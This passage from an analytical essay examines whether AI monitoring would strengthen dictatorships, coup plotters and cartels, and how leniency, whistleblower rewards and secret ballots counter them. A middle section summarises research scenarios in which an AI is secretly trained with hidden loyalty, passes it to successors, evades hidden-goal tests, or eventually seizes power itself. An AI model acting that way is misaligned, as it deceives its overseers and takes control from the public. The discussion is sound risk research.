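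Beijing also uses the public to watch local officials. Frantz and colleagues cite research by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, who found that Chinese censors often leave complaints about local corruption online, which helps the central government judge officials' performance. This requires the government to tolerate some criticism. But an official who controls a surveillance system can use it to silence complaints. In Henan province in 2022, people who had lost access to their bank deposits tried to travel to a protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their Covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling.

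### False alarms, missed threats and better models

The Henan case appears in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026), a *Journal of Democracy* article arguing that AI can't give rulers reliable control over a whole population. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. A low threshold flags many innocent people, whose treatment creates anger, while a high one misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that rulers must accept one problem or the other, and that they tend to swing between the two.

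The main example is China's zero-Covid policy. For almost three years, officials enforced lockdowns and used health codes to control movement. Errors and abuses caused resentment, and in November 2022 people in several cities protested by holding up blank sheets of paper. The government lifted most restrictions on 7 December but also detained some protesters.

This shows that a harsh policy can provoke a backlash, but it is weak evidence about systems that predict disloyalty. The codes were meant to identify people at risk of carrying a virus, and many protesters were angry about the lockdowns themselves rather than about errors in the software. The regime also survived the protests. In Iran, AI-driven cameras failed to make women obey the dress code or to prevent the huge protests of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived those protests through extreme violence,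 which may have killed more than 30,000 people. This suggests that a regime with willing armed forces can survive the failure of its surveillance.

The statistical part of the argument is stronger. Suppose ten people in a million are real threats, and a system misclassifies 1 per cent of the threats and 1 per cent of the innocent. It catches nearly all ten threats but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic.

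Computing power can, however, change a system's error rates. For a given model, lowering one kind of error raises the other, but a better model can lower both. The table shows how many innocent people a system would flag for each real threat it caught. It also applies the same error rates to the earlier example of 2,000 senior officials, three of whom are plotting.

| Error rate | One million citizens, ten threats | 2,000 officials, three plotters |
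|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | about 7 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.7 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.07 |

The problem is far smaller for officials because plotters make up a larger share of the group. A ruler could investigate seven innocent officials to find each plotter, but could hardly investigate 1,000 innocent citizens for each threat without anyone noticing. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at tracking people the state already has on file, which includes every general and minister. Their argument is therefore much more reassuring about control of populations than about control of ruling coalitions.

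They give two good reasons to doubt that error rates will keep falling. People adapt by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or meeting in person, so the model learns from behaviour that has already changed. Officials and suppliers also distort the data. In addition, coups are rare, so a model has few examples of plotting to learn from. A general who complains about the ruler to a friend may sound much like one who is recruiting for a coup. An error rate of 0.01 per cent is therefore unlikely soon.

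A false alarm also does less damage if the ruler responds to it gently. Anastasopoulos and Lian assume that the state must either act on alarms automatically or send them to human analysts, who soon fall behind. AI could do much of the analysts' work. If a second, independent check were wrong 1 per cent of the time, it would reduce the number of innocent people flagged in the example from 10,000 to about 100. But the two checks would need to use different information, because a second model that read the same ambiguous messages would probably make many of the same mistakes.

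Human review may be a weak safeguard in practice. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used for policing, surveillance or similar purposes, including ones in China and Russia. It found that operators often failed to follow the rules for checking the systems' output, which made human oversight ineffective. This would leave more false alarms uncorrected, as Anastasopoulos and Lian fear, and give fewer people a chance to refuse an unjust order.

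### When rulers believe their own data

Surveillance can make a ruler less well informed if the people being watched change what they say. Xu points out that preventive repression may teach citizens to hide their views, which makes it harder to identify opponents later. Governments can limit this by keeping arrests quiet, but then the arrests frighten fewer people.

Fear of surveillance may also wear off. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and each other. The effect weakens as people get used to the cameras and learn how much they can get away with. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the exaggerated belief in the state's powers a bluff, which can collapse once people see the system fail. Kuran's account of 1989 suggests that a ruler who mistook fearful obedience for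 support would be badly prepared when that happened.

Officials distort information too, because their careers depend on it. They hide unrest if the central government rewards stability and report threats that don't exist if it rewards vigilance. For a 2018 study, Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen obtained internal reports from a Chinese agency that monitored online complaints for its superiors. They found that the agency systematically left out allegations of corruption against lower-level officials and their associates. Karpa and colleagues add that censorship makes this problem worse, because a government without independent sources depends on regional officials and security services that may have their own agendas.

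An AI system that read the original complaints would remove one layer of distortion, as the automatic pollution sensors did. It would give the ruler a more accurate picture of what people wrote, but they would still write knowing that the state was reading.

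## Scenarios in which AI helps a few people seize and keep power

Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so researchers who worry about it write scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how it could happen. Past coups are a poor guide because, although more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, hardly any of those were in established democracies. A scenario can show that the steps fit together and what conditions they need, but not how likely they are. Each added detail makes the story less probable, even though it also makes it easier to imagine.

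The estimated chance of an AI-enabled coup depends heavily on how many steps and routes the forecaster happens to think of. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, put the chance of one in the United States at about 10 per cent in a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He called the number "very made up". He reasoned roughly that a coup might need two uncertain steps, each with a 40 per cent chance, which gives 16 per cent. Four such steps would give under 3 per cent, and two independent routes of two steps each would give 29 per cent.

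### Three ways to need fewer supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen to a ruler's dependence on soldiers, officials and workers if AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

One danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. This requires machines that can do the work of soldiers and officials, institutions that adopt them, and a leader who can decide whom they obey. Military competition could push institutions to adopt the machines hastily. A leader could also plausibly control the machines' loyalty, because a head of state is often the legal commander of the armed forces. In one scenario, a government trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settles which takes priority. A president could argue for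 such robots in public, without a secret plot. Davidson thinks this route could work by itself.

Another danger is hidden loyalty, in which someone at an AI company, most likely a senior executive, secretly trains a system to serve them while it appears to serve its users. The system helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on, until versions of it control weapons. In the interview, Davidson described several obstacles. If an old copy survives, someone may expose the loyalty years later with a better test. Armed forces would probably use hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotter would need hidden control of enough of them. The plotter would ideally also recruit the team that shapes the model's behaviour and the team that tests it for hidden goals. Members of those teams might talk, unless the company had already given their jobs to AI.

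The last danger is that a few executives or officials have far better AI than everyone else. They could use it to outmanoeuvre opponents, hack military systems or build weapons in automated factories. Davidson was unsure whether this advantage would be enough for a coup, and thought the plotters would mainly use it to get AI loyal to them into the armed forces.

A company can control access to an AI model, but perhaps only briefly. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, and chose which organisations could use it to secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

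### Watching accomplices or replacing them

None of these dangers requires a coalition to watch its own members. Davidson and colleagues discuss surveillance mainly as a tool governments could expand and use against opponents. Their analysis therefore gives much stronger reason to worry about AI that makes accomplices unnecessary than about AI that keeps them loyal.

Before a seizure of power, monitoring mostly helps whoever already runs the state. Officers planning a coup can't easily put software on their colleagues' phones, and if an accomplice talks, they may find out too late to save the plot. Replacing accomplices with AI helps plotters more than monitoring them does, because it leaves fewer people who could inform.

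A coup's success depends largely on what people believe about everyone else. Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They may seize a radio station, or gather the senior officers, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most of the others prefer the government, because the loyal officers don't know they are the majority.

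A monitor could help either side at this point. If it showed every unit that most of the others were loyal, the plotters' bluff would fail. If only the plotters saw the results, they would know which commanders to isolate. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, plotters hack the AI system that advises the armed forces and use it to tell everyone that the coup has succeeded. If the army were automated, plotters wouldn't need to persuade anyone. Davidson suggested that control of a tenth of the machines might be enough if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

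Once a ruler has taken power, being able to replace people matters more than being able to monitor them. In Myerson's example, the ruler collects 90 a year and spends 75 of it on 30 captains. With perfect monitoring, the ruler would know which captains were disloyal, but would still have to pay the others enough to make fighting worthwhile. If machines could do each captain's work for 0.5 a year, the ruler would spend 15 and keep 75. Ordinary citizens could lose influence too. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. A ruler with automated soldiers, officials and workers would depend less on citizens' cooperation.

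Accomplices who expect to be replaced have a strong reason to refuse to help or to expose the plot while they still can. But some may not know what they are helping to build, and others may accept money instead of power. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that huge returns on investment could make many of today's elite rich enough not to resist.

Hadshar also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In her scenario, elections continue, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Most people have no job and vote for whoever promises the best state payments, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats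 it as a tail risk (unlikely but very harmful). If power became concentrated this way, there might be no secret agreement to enforce, and so little use for AI monitoring.

### What a permanent regime would have to survive

Many of these writers worry that an AI-backed regime could last indefinitely, which would require it to escape every cause of collapse. Svolik's count of 303 deposed rulers roughly shows how much each kind of protection would help. The table uses the same assumptions as before and starts from an average of seven years in power.

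| The ruler is immune to | Removals that could still happen | Average time to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 303 | 7 years |
| Insiders | 98 | 22 years |
| Insiders, uprisings and public pressure | 36 | 59 years |
| All of these and assassins | 16 | 133 years |

Monitoring most directly affects the threat from insiders. Protection from insiders and the public would be enough for most rulers to stay in power until they died, so the regime's survival would then depend on who succeeded them.

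Succession is central to the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's. Caplan concluded that the most dangerous technology would be one that helped such regimes solve the problem of succession.

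An AI monitor could help a regime last by screening possible successors. Suppose each ruler serves 20 years and each new one has a 20 per cent chance of being a reformer who dismantles the system. The regime then has a 33 per cent chance of surviving five successions. If screening removes half of the reformers from the pool of candidates, the chance rises to 55 per cent. Over 50 successions, or a thousand years, the chance with screening is about 1 in 360. Screening also can't exclude people who change their minds after taking office. Regimes can sometimes manage succession without AI, though, as North Korea did when it twice handed power from father to son.

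An AI ruler would avoid succession. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the main argument for this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill summarises how a dominant power could use AGI to preserve a constitution. The power would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and give the AGI authority over police and military machines. It would also store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions' goals had drifted.

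This last step monitors machines rather than human allies. Copies are good protection against accidents. If five sites each had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing their copy in a given year, and the operators replaced any lost copies at the end of it, the chance of losing all five in the same year would be one in ten billion. But if the original's interpretation of the constitution was wrong, every copy would have the same flaw, and comparing later versions with the original wouldn't reveal it. The argument therefore depends on people getting the AI's goals right at the start.

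Monitoring seems less important for preventing revolts. The studies of China suggest that surveillance can reduce protest, but the evidence that it keeps regimes in power is weak. Uprisings often succeed because soldiers won't fire on the crowd, and rulers with robots that always obeyed wouldn't face that problem. MacAskill imagines rulers who can design the preferences of AI citizens and perhaps of people's children. Such rulers wouldn't need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

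Monitoring allies or citizens also doesn't remove foreign rivals. Hadshar pointed out that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. According to Caplan, rivals affect succession too, because a totalitarian state that wants to keep up with freer countries has to let its future leaders have contact with them, which may weaken those leaders' faith in the system. AI might ease that dilemma by doing the scientific work that now requires contact with foreigners.

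In his 2008 chapter, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. These numbers are guesses, but they show that he thought the risk depended heavily on whether rival countries survived. He wasn't especially alarmed by it, and wrote in an Econlib (2008) post about the book containing his chapter that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause.

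A country, company or regime could remove its rivals or make them harmless in several ways. One country might use a temporary lead in AI to dominate the rest, or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could overthrow a well-armed regime. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* raises the possibility that a country or company could seize enough energy and materials in the solar system to outgrow everyone else without a war. All of these scenarios rely on a lasting advantage in technology or resources, which cheap monitoring of coalition members wouldn't provide.

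### Who would control the AI monitor?

Plotters, like members of a ruling coalition, may reject a powerful AI monitor because they fear that whoever controls it will use it against the others.

Suppose three partners plan to seize power and split the proceeds equally. Without an AI monitor, they have a 30 per cent chance of success, so each can expect 10 per cent of the prize. With one, their chance is 60 per cent, but the partner who controls it may then cut the others out. If the other two see a 50 per cent chance of betrayal, they again expect 10 per cent each. If they think betrayal is more likely than that, they should refuse the monitor, even though it doubles the plot's chance of success. They would be more willing to accept it if a failed coup meant prison, and less willing if betrayal meant death.

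Joint control could solve this problem. MacAskill suggests that two countries could design all their police and military AI to uphold a treaty, as long as each could verify the other's systems. Partners in a coup could try the same thing. This would give them the independent enforcer that cartels and dictatorships have always lacked, and could strengthen a coalition far more than monitoring alone. But a partner with weaker AI might not be able to find a hidden loyalty in a stronger partner's system. Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether permanent enforcement by AI will be technically possible.

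The partners would also have to agree on their shares first, and each would have more reason to hold out for better terms if the agreement were permanent. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an extra $1 million a year is worth about $4.3 million today if the deal lasts five years, but $20 million if it lasts for ever. Even an AI that enforced agreements perfectly couldn't settle this dispute, because there would be no agreement yet to enforce.

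Replacing the partners with copies of the ruler might not end the rivalry either. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling every position in the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He argues that such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. This would work if the copies cared only about the same policies, but if each wanted to rule in person, as Stalin did, they would be rivals with identical talents. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, a group of ten equally powerful members isn't stable, because seven of them can safely eliminate the other three.

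### Rivals with the same tools, and servants that disobey

Opponents could also use AI to uncover or resist a plot. When Filan raised this in the interview, Davidson replied that opponents might have much weaker systems or no authority to use them where it mattered. For example, a legislature might have excellent AI advisers but couldn't install its own software on the army's robots. This reply is convincing if the plotter is a head of state who already controls the hardware, but less so if the plotter is a company executive, who would need a large technical lead over competitors and the government for long enough to act.

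The spread of AI could also weaken states instead of strengthening their rulers. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AGI could push societies towards despotism by improving surveillance and control, or towards weak government by empowering groups outside the state. In the second case, a ruling clique might lose control of the country even if it could monitor its own members perfectly.

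Plotters also have to trust the AI. Filan argued that a company able to train an AI to hide its loyalty should worry that the AI is hiding other goals from the company. A wealthy executive might not accept even a 5 per cent chance of handing power to a machine with its own aims. Davidson answered that the company could keep some tests secret from the AI, so that it never learned how to pass them. He also expects hidden loyalties to become possible before AI can hide its own goals equally well, because a company could put a large research effort into instilling a loyalty.

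He conceded that plotters would probably have to spread their AI through the armed forces faster than they otherwise would, and that fear of losing control of it might stop them. But an overconfident executive might not feel that fear, and could carry out a coup with an AI that only seemed loyal. The AI might later take power for itself.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of the AI they adopt. He expects officials to become less able to hold autonomous systems to account as governments build them into their basic functions. His argument is mainly conceptual, and he doesn't show that an authoritarian government has already lost control in this way, but he does identify a risk for rulers who replace people with AI. Thousands of copies of one AI system could all stop obeying at the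 same moment, while human allies usually have different interests and have to find one another before they can act together.

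## Countermeasures that reward members for breaking ranks

Members of a coalition have different interests, so outsiders can try to persuade one to betray the rest. Competition authorities do this through leniency programmes, which waive or reduce the punishment of a cartel member that reports the cartel. A report can end the cartel at once, unlike a price cut.

### Automatic amnesty for the first to report

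The United States has offered leniency to cartel members since 1978, but at first officials had wide discretion over each case and few firms applied. In 1993 it made amnesty automatic for the first firm to report. A firm could also get amnesty after an investigation had begun if the Justice Department still lacked strong evidence. The amnesty covered every executive and employee who cooperated. By 2000, applications had risen to about two a month (Arnold & Porter, 2000).

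Only one firm per cartel can get amnesty, and some have missed it by hours. Hammond (2004), in *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program*, imagines an emergency meeting of a five-member cartel with one member missing. The missing member may have missed a flight or may be talking to prosecutors, and the others have to decide whether to wait and find out. Hammond, who ran the US Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, argues that leniency works only if firms fear both heavy penalties and discovery, and can predict how the authorities will treat them.

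The European Commission introduced a leniency programme in 1996, but few firms came forward because they couldn't tell how much their fines would fall. In 2002 it offered almost automatic immunity to the first firm to report, and applications rose about tenfold, according to Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*. Unlike the American programme, the European one also reduces fines by up to 50 per cent for firms that report later.

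### Staying, cheating or reporting

Suppose a firm expects its cartel to last five more years and earn it $10 million a year. If it secretly undercuts the other members, it earns $30 million a year until they notice and the cartel collapses. If the authorities convict the cartel, the firm pays a $200 million fine, even if it has cheated or left by then. If it is the first to report the cartel, it pays nothing but gives up its future cartel profits.

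*Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* (Connor, 2011) found that most published estimates put the share of cartels that authorities uncover between 10 and 33 per cent. The table shows the value of each choice in millions of dollars at two detection risks within that range. It ignores discounting and assumes that a firm that cheats and then reports is the first to report.

| Choice | Cheating noticed after 2 years, 20% risk of conviction | Noticed after 1 day, 20% risk | Noticed after 1 day, 30% risk |
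|---|---|---|---|
| Stay loyal | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Cheat secretly | 20 | −40 | −60 |
| Cheat, then report just before the others notice | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Report at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Faster detection makes cheating unprofitable, but it doesn't change what the firm gets from reporting the cartel at once. The firm does better to report if the risk of conviction is above 25 per cent, however quickly the others would notice a price cut. A firm that had expected such a high risk wouldn't have joined, so reports come from cartels where something has changed since the firm joined.

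Each member's decision depends partly on how likely it thinks the others are to report, so a small loss of trust can change that decision. Suppose the authorities would never find the cartel unless a member reported it, and the firm thinks each of the other five members has a 5 per cent chance of reporting. Its risk of conviction is then 23 per cent, and it stays in the cartel. If it raises its estimate to 6 per cent each, the risk is 27 per cent, and it should report.

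This suggests that an AI monitor that only checked prices and sales would give a cartel little direct protection from a leniency programme, though the inference comes from a simple model and nobody has tested it on cartels with AI monitors. Monitoring could still help indirectly by making loyalty more valuable. If monitoring extended the cartel's expected life from five years to eight, the firm would report only when the risk exceeded 40 per cent.

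A monitor that read executives' messages might also detect a member's plan to confess. But a member who learned that another was about to confess would be safest confessing first, which would also end the cartel. Even a false alarm could prompt a confession this way. A warning would help the cartel only if members could stop the planned confession with a bribe or a threat.

The cartel could instead threaten to retaliate, for example by selling below cost in the informer's main market. If that would cost the informer $20 million, it would report only if the risk were above 35 per cent. Cartels could also leave members with less to report. Competition Policy International (2019) asked whether leniency would still work if future collusion left no "paper trail" proving intent. An AI auditor that deleted its data, like the one Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sketched, would leave a repentant member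 with little evidence to offer prosecutors.

### Has leniency reduced the number of cartels?

More convictions could mean that authorities are catching a larger share of cartels, or that there are more cartels to catch. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, dealt with this by looking at how the number of discoveries changed over time. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authorities find 10 per cent of them each year. If leniency doubles that rate, discoveries rise from 10 to 20. If discoveries later fall to eight while the rate stays at 20 per cent, there are 40 cartels left.

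Miller applied a more careful version of this reasoning to every American cartel case over a 20-year period that included the 1993 reform. The pattern of discoveries was consistent with both better detection and fewer new cartels. But the study covers one reform in one country, and other changes around the same time, such as the wider crackdown after the lysine case, could have contributed. Steffen Brenner's similar study of the EU's 1996 programme found no significant deterrent effect, perhaps because that programme promised firms so little.

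### Experiments with fines, amnesty and rewards

Experimenters can count every cartel that forms in the lab, including those that authorities would have missed. For *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2008), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play pricing games in pairs. Each player earned 100 points a round if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. A player who charged 7 while their partner charged 9 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. After each round, a pair had an 85 per cent chance of staying together.

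Two players formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices. In the versions with an antitrust law, the authorities had a 10 per cent chance of discovering a cartel each round and fined each member 200 points. Members could also report the cartel, either secretly before they saw each other's prices or openly afterwards. With fines alone, a member who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a member who alone reported paid nothing. With rewards, that member also received the partner's fine.

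| | No antitrust law | Fines only | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance of a report when players formed a cartel | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price in cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Players saw each other's prices at the end of every round, so these cartels already had fast and accurate monitoring. This monitoring didn't stop members from reporting, because they could report secretly before their price cut became visible. This fits the inference about AI monitors, although a real cartel might detect cheating before the cheater gained much.

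Leniency prevented many cartels but seems to have made the remaining ones more stable. Players who cheated on an established cartel then earned an average of 119 points a round under leniency and 160 under fines alone. Bigoni and colleagues think players were more reluctant to cheat because they realised that a partner they had reported would be unlikely to cooperate again. As a result, leniency did not significantly lower the average price compared with having no antitrust law.

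Rewards worked much better. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed them. Many had apparently formed a cartel only to trick their partner and collect the reward. No pair took turns reporting to share the rewards, but players could exchange only price proposals, so they had no easy way to arrange it.

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) reports a second experiment, using data from 256 students in Rome, on whether leniency still works when the authorities never discover a cartel by themselves. When only a partner's report could expose a cartel, players tried to form one nearly 50 percentage points less often with a fine of 1,000 points and leniency than with no law. Raising the authorities' chance of discovery from zero to 2 per cent made no significant further difference.

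Fear of betrayal therefore seems to explain much of leniency's effect. Better policing by an AI monitor might not reduce that fear, but it could be reduced by credible evidence that no member was preparing to report. However, participants in this experiment, as in the others, did not risk prison.

### When amnesty helps wrongdoers

Partial leniency can make a threat to report believable, which gives wrongdoers a way to enforce their agreements. In Spagnolo's example, a contractor bribes an official in advance for a contract, and each faces a fine of 100 and a 20 per cent chance of getting caught. Suppose there is no leniency and the official takes the bribe but does nothing. Reporting would cost the contractor 100, while staying silent costs an expected 20, so the official can safely ignore a threat to report.

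Now suppose a leniency programme cuts the fine to 10 for anyone who reports. A cheated contractor is then better off reporting, so the official has to deliver the contract. If the contract is worth 50 to the contractor, staying silent after receiving it is worth 30, so the two can trust each other. A reward of 60 for reporting would prevent the deal, because the contractor would gain by reporting even after getting the contract, and the official, expecting this, would refuse.

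Bigoni and colleagues found that people may carry out such threats even without leniency. In the version with fines only, players openly reported a cheating partner in 29 per cent of cases, although they had to pay the fine themselves. In Rome, the average cartel price was 5.0 when players could report and 3.6 when they could not. Reporting served as a punishment that helped hold cartels together. Bigoni and colleagues doubt that this matters much for real cartels, which usually have more members and face other penalties.

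Generous discounts can also make collusion less risky. The firm in the earlier example might be able to count on halving its fine by cooperating after someone else had reported. At a 30 per cent risk of conviction, loyalty would then be worth $20 million instead of minus $10 million, so the firm would stay in the cartel. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, accept that leniency can encourage collusion by lowering its expected cost, but find that under the best policy the gain in enforcement outweighs this effect.

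### From secret meetings to public signals

Firms that give up secret meetings may find legal ways to coordinate. In *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*, Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2016) studied companies listed on American stock markets from 1994 to 2012, while other countries were introducing leniency laws. They compared industries that traded heavily with those countries with industries that didn't. The laws made international cartels riskier for the industries that did, and known cartels involving American firms were more likely to break up.

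After the laws passed, the exposed firms less often redacted details such as prices in the customer contracts they published. They named more of their large customers and said more about their products on calls with analysts. They said less about their competitive position, which might have interested antitrust authorities, and no more than before about their own purchases. Profits fell at firms that kept their old disclosure habits but held up at those that revealed more.

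This evidence doesn't prove that the firms were colluding, and the more open firms may have been stronger to begin with. But the pattern is hard to explain as a general move towards openness. If Bourveau and colleagues are right, AI could help firms switch from secret agreements to coordinating through public documents, since software could read every contract and analyst call in an industry within minutes. Leniency would do little to stop this, because a firm that had only read public documents would have no secret agreement to confess.

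### Rewards for employees

The defector may be a person rather than a firm. Since 1994 the United States has offered individuals their own amnesty, so a company must race its employees to report. Hammond gives the example of a secretary who has faxed price lists to a competitor for her boss. If the company learns of this and delays, the secretary or her boss could report first and leave the company without amnesty.

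The lysine case shows how little control a company may have over whether an employee informs on it. FBI agents came to Archer Daniels Midland to investigate a supposed extortion attempt, and Mark Whitacre told one of them about the price-fixing. He then secretly recorded meetings for more than two years. He later spent over eight years in prison, mostly for stealing from the company. The executives he exposed served far less time.

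Spagnolo notes that even honest whistleblowers often lose friends and struggle to find work, and concludes that they need both good protection and substantial rewards. The United States has long given people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. In July 2025, the Justice Department and the Postal Service introduced rewards for individuals who report antitrust crimes (Weil, 2026). In January 2026, they announced the first payment, which gave an informant $1 million from a $3.28 million fine for rigging bids in online used-car auctions (Morgan Lewis, *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program*, 2026). A senior official spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports, but it is too early to know whether the programme deters cartels.

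Rewards also raise the amount a firm must pay to keep its employees quiet. Spagnolo describes a model by Cécile Aubert, William Kovacic and Patrick Rey in which a colluding firm has to pay off every employee who knows about the cartel. If each could collect $1 million for reporting it and 20 people knew, the firm might have to pay $20 million. If software exchanged the cartel's figures and only three people knew, the firm might have to pay only $3 million. AI could therefore weaken reward schemes by leaving fewer human witnesses, even if it never caught anyone preparing to report.

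### Protection for staff at AI companies

In Davidson's scenario, an executive secretly trains an AI system to be loyal to them, and the company's own staff are best placed to expose the plot. California's SB 53 has protected some AI company staff from retaliation since January 2026. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at leading AI developers. They can report violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

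The law defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage, so it may not cover someone who found a hidden loyalty that had not yet endangered anyone. It also pays no reward. The EU's AI Act extended European whistleblower protection, from August 2026, to people who report violations of the act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in May 2025, proposed broader protection that included contractors.

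Protection after reporting may not be enough for an engineer with millions of dollars in company shares. A company that used AI to search staff messages and file access records could also often work out who had used an anonymous channel. Letting staff report directly to an outside authority reduces this problem, but they still need evidence, and collecting it leaves traces.

### Officers who defect and rulers who leave

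A leniency programme needs an authority that is stronger than the coalition and can keep its promises. In a dictatorship that authority is usually the ruler, who can pardon a plotter for exposing a coup. An ally who wants to betray the ruler has no similar authority to turn to. The first officer to abandon a regime is also usually in the most danger, because the regime can still punish deserters, whereas the first firm to report a cartel is the safest.

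Opposition leaders and foreign governments can offer guarantees instead. In January 2019 Venezuela's opposition-led legislature promised amnesty to soldiers and officials who helped restore democracy. The head of the intelligence service, Manuel Cristopher Figuera, broke with President Nicolás Maduro during an uprising that April, and the United States lifted its sanctions on him a week later. But most commanders stayed loyal, and the uprising failed.

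Officers also have reason to doubt such promises. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States dropped leaflets urging Iraqi soldiers not to fight, and many went home. Two months after the invasion began, the occupation authority dissolved their army. Argentina passed laws in 1986 and 1987 that shielded most officers from prosecution for the crimes of its military dictatorship. But its Congress annulled those laws in 2003, and courts have since convicted hundreds of people.

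Offers of exile have a similar record. Ferdinand Marcos left the Philippines for Hawaii in 1986 and died there three years later without going to prison. Charles Taylor gave up power in Liberia in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and he is serving a 50-year sentence for war crimes. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that rulers responsible for atrocities became much less likely to go into exile after 1998, the year British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London. Prosecuting such rulers may deter atrocities, but it also gives those who have already committed them a reason to hold on to power.

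AI monitoring would make it riskier for an officer to defect, even if the guarantee were sincere. An officer who has an 80 per cent chance of getting away safely, and thinks the guarantee is 80 per cent likely to hold, has a 64 per cent chance of ending up safe. If surveillance cut the chance of getting away to 30 per cent, even a perfectly reliable guarantee would leave the officer with only a 30 per cent chance. Offers of exile to the ruler avoid this problem, because a ruler who controls the monitoring can negotiate without fear of being caught. But the ruler also has less reason to leave if monitoring protects them from their allies.

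## Countermeasures that limit what a coalition can see and control

Leniency and rewards work only when a member is willing to betray the coalition, and AI monitoring could make betrayal more dangerous. Outsiders can act without a defector by hiding information from the coalition, using AI to look for collusion, protecting competitors, or restricting what AI systems will do. The secret ballot has the longest record of these measures. Most of the measures aimed at AI are still proposals.

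### How Chilean landowners lost control of votes

Before 1958, Chile's political parties issued their own ballot papers, and voters had to ask for the paper of the party they wanted. This made it easy for landowners to find out how their workers voted. A law passed in May 1958 replaced the party papers with a single official ballot that listed every party.

*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains why landowners could control votes more cheaply than parties could buy them. A landowner can't easily see how hard someone is working, so the job has to pay enough that the worker fears losing it. The landowner can then use that fear to control the worker's vote.

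Suppose a job with a landowner is worth $100 a year more to a worker than the next-best option, and voting for their preferred party is worth $10. The worker will vote as the landowner wishes if voting freely would raise their risk of dismissal by more than 10 percentage points. Voting freely can raise that risk by nearly 100 points under an open ballot, but doesn't raise it at all under a perfectly secret one.

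Baland and Robinson compared the elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by about 30 percentage points where permanent farm workers (*inquilinos*) made up a large share of voters, and by about 16 points elsewhere. In 1957 the right did better in places with more of these workers, but by 1965 that link had disappeared.

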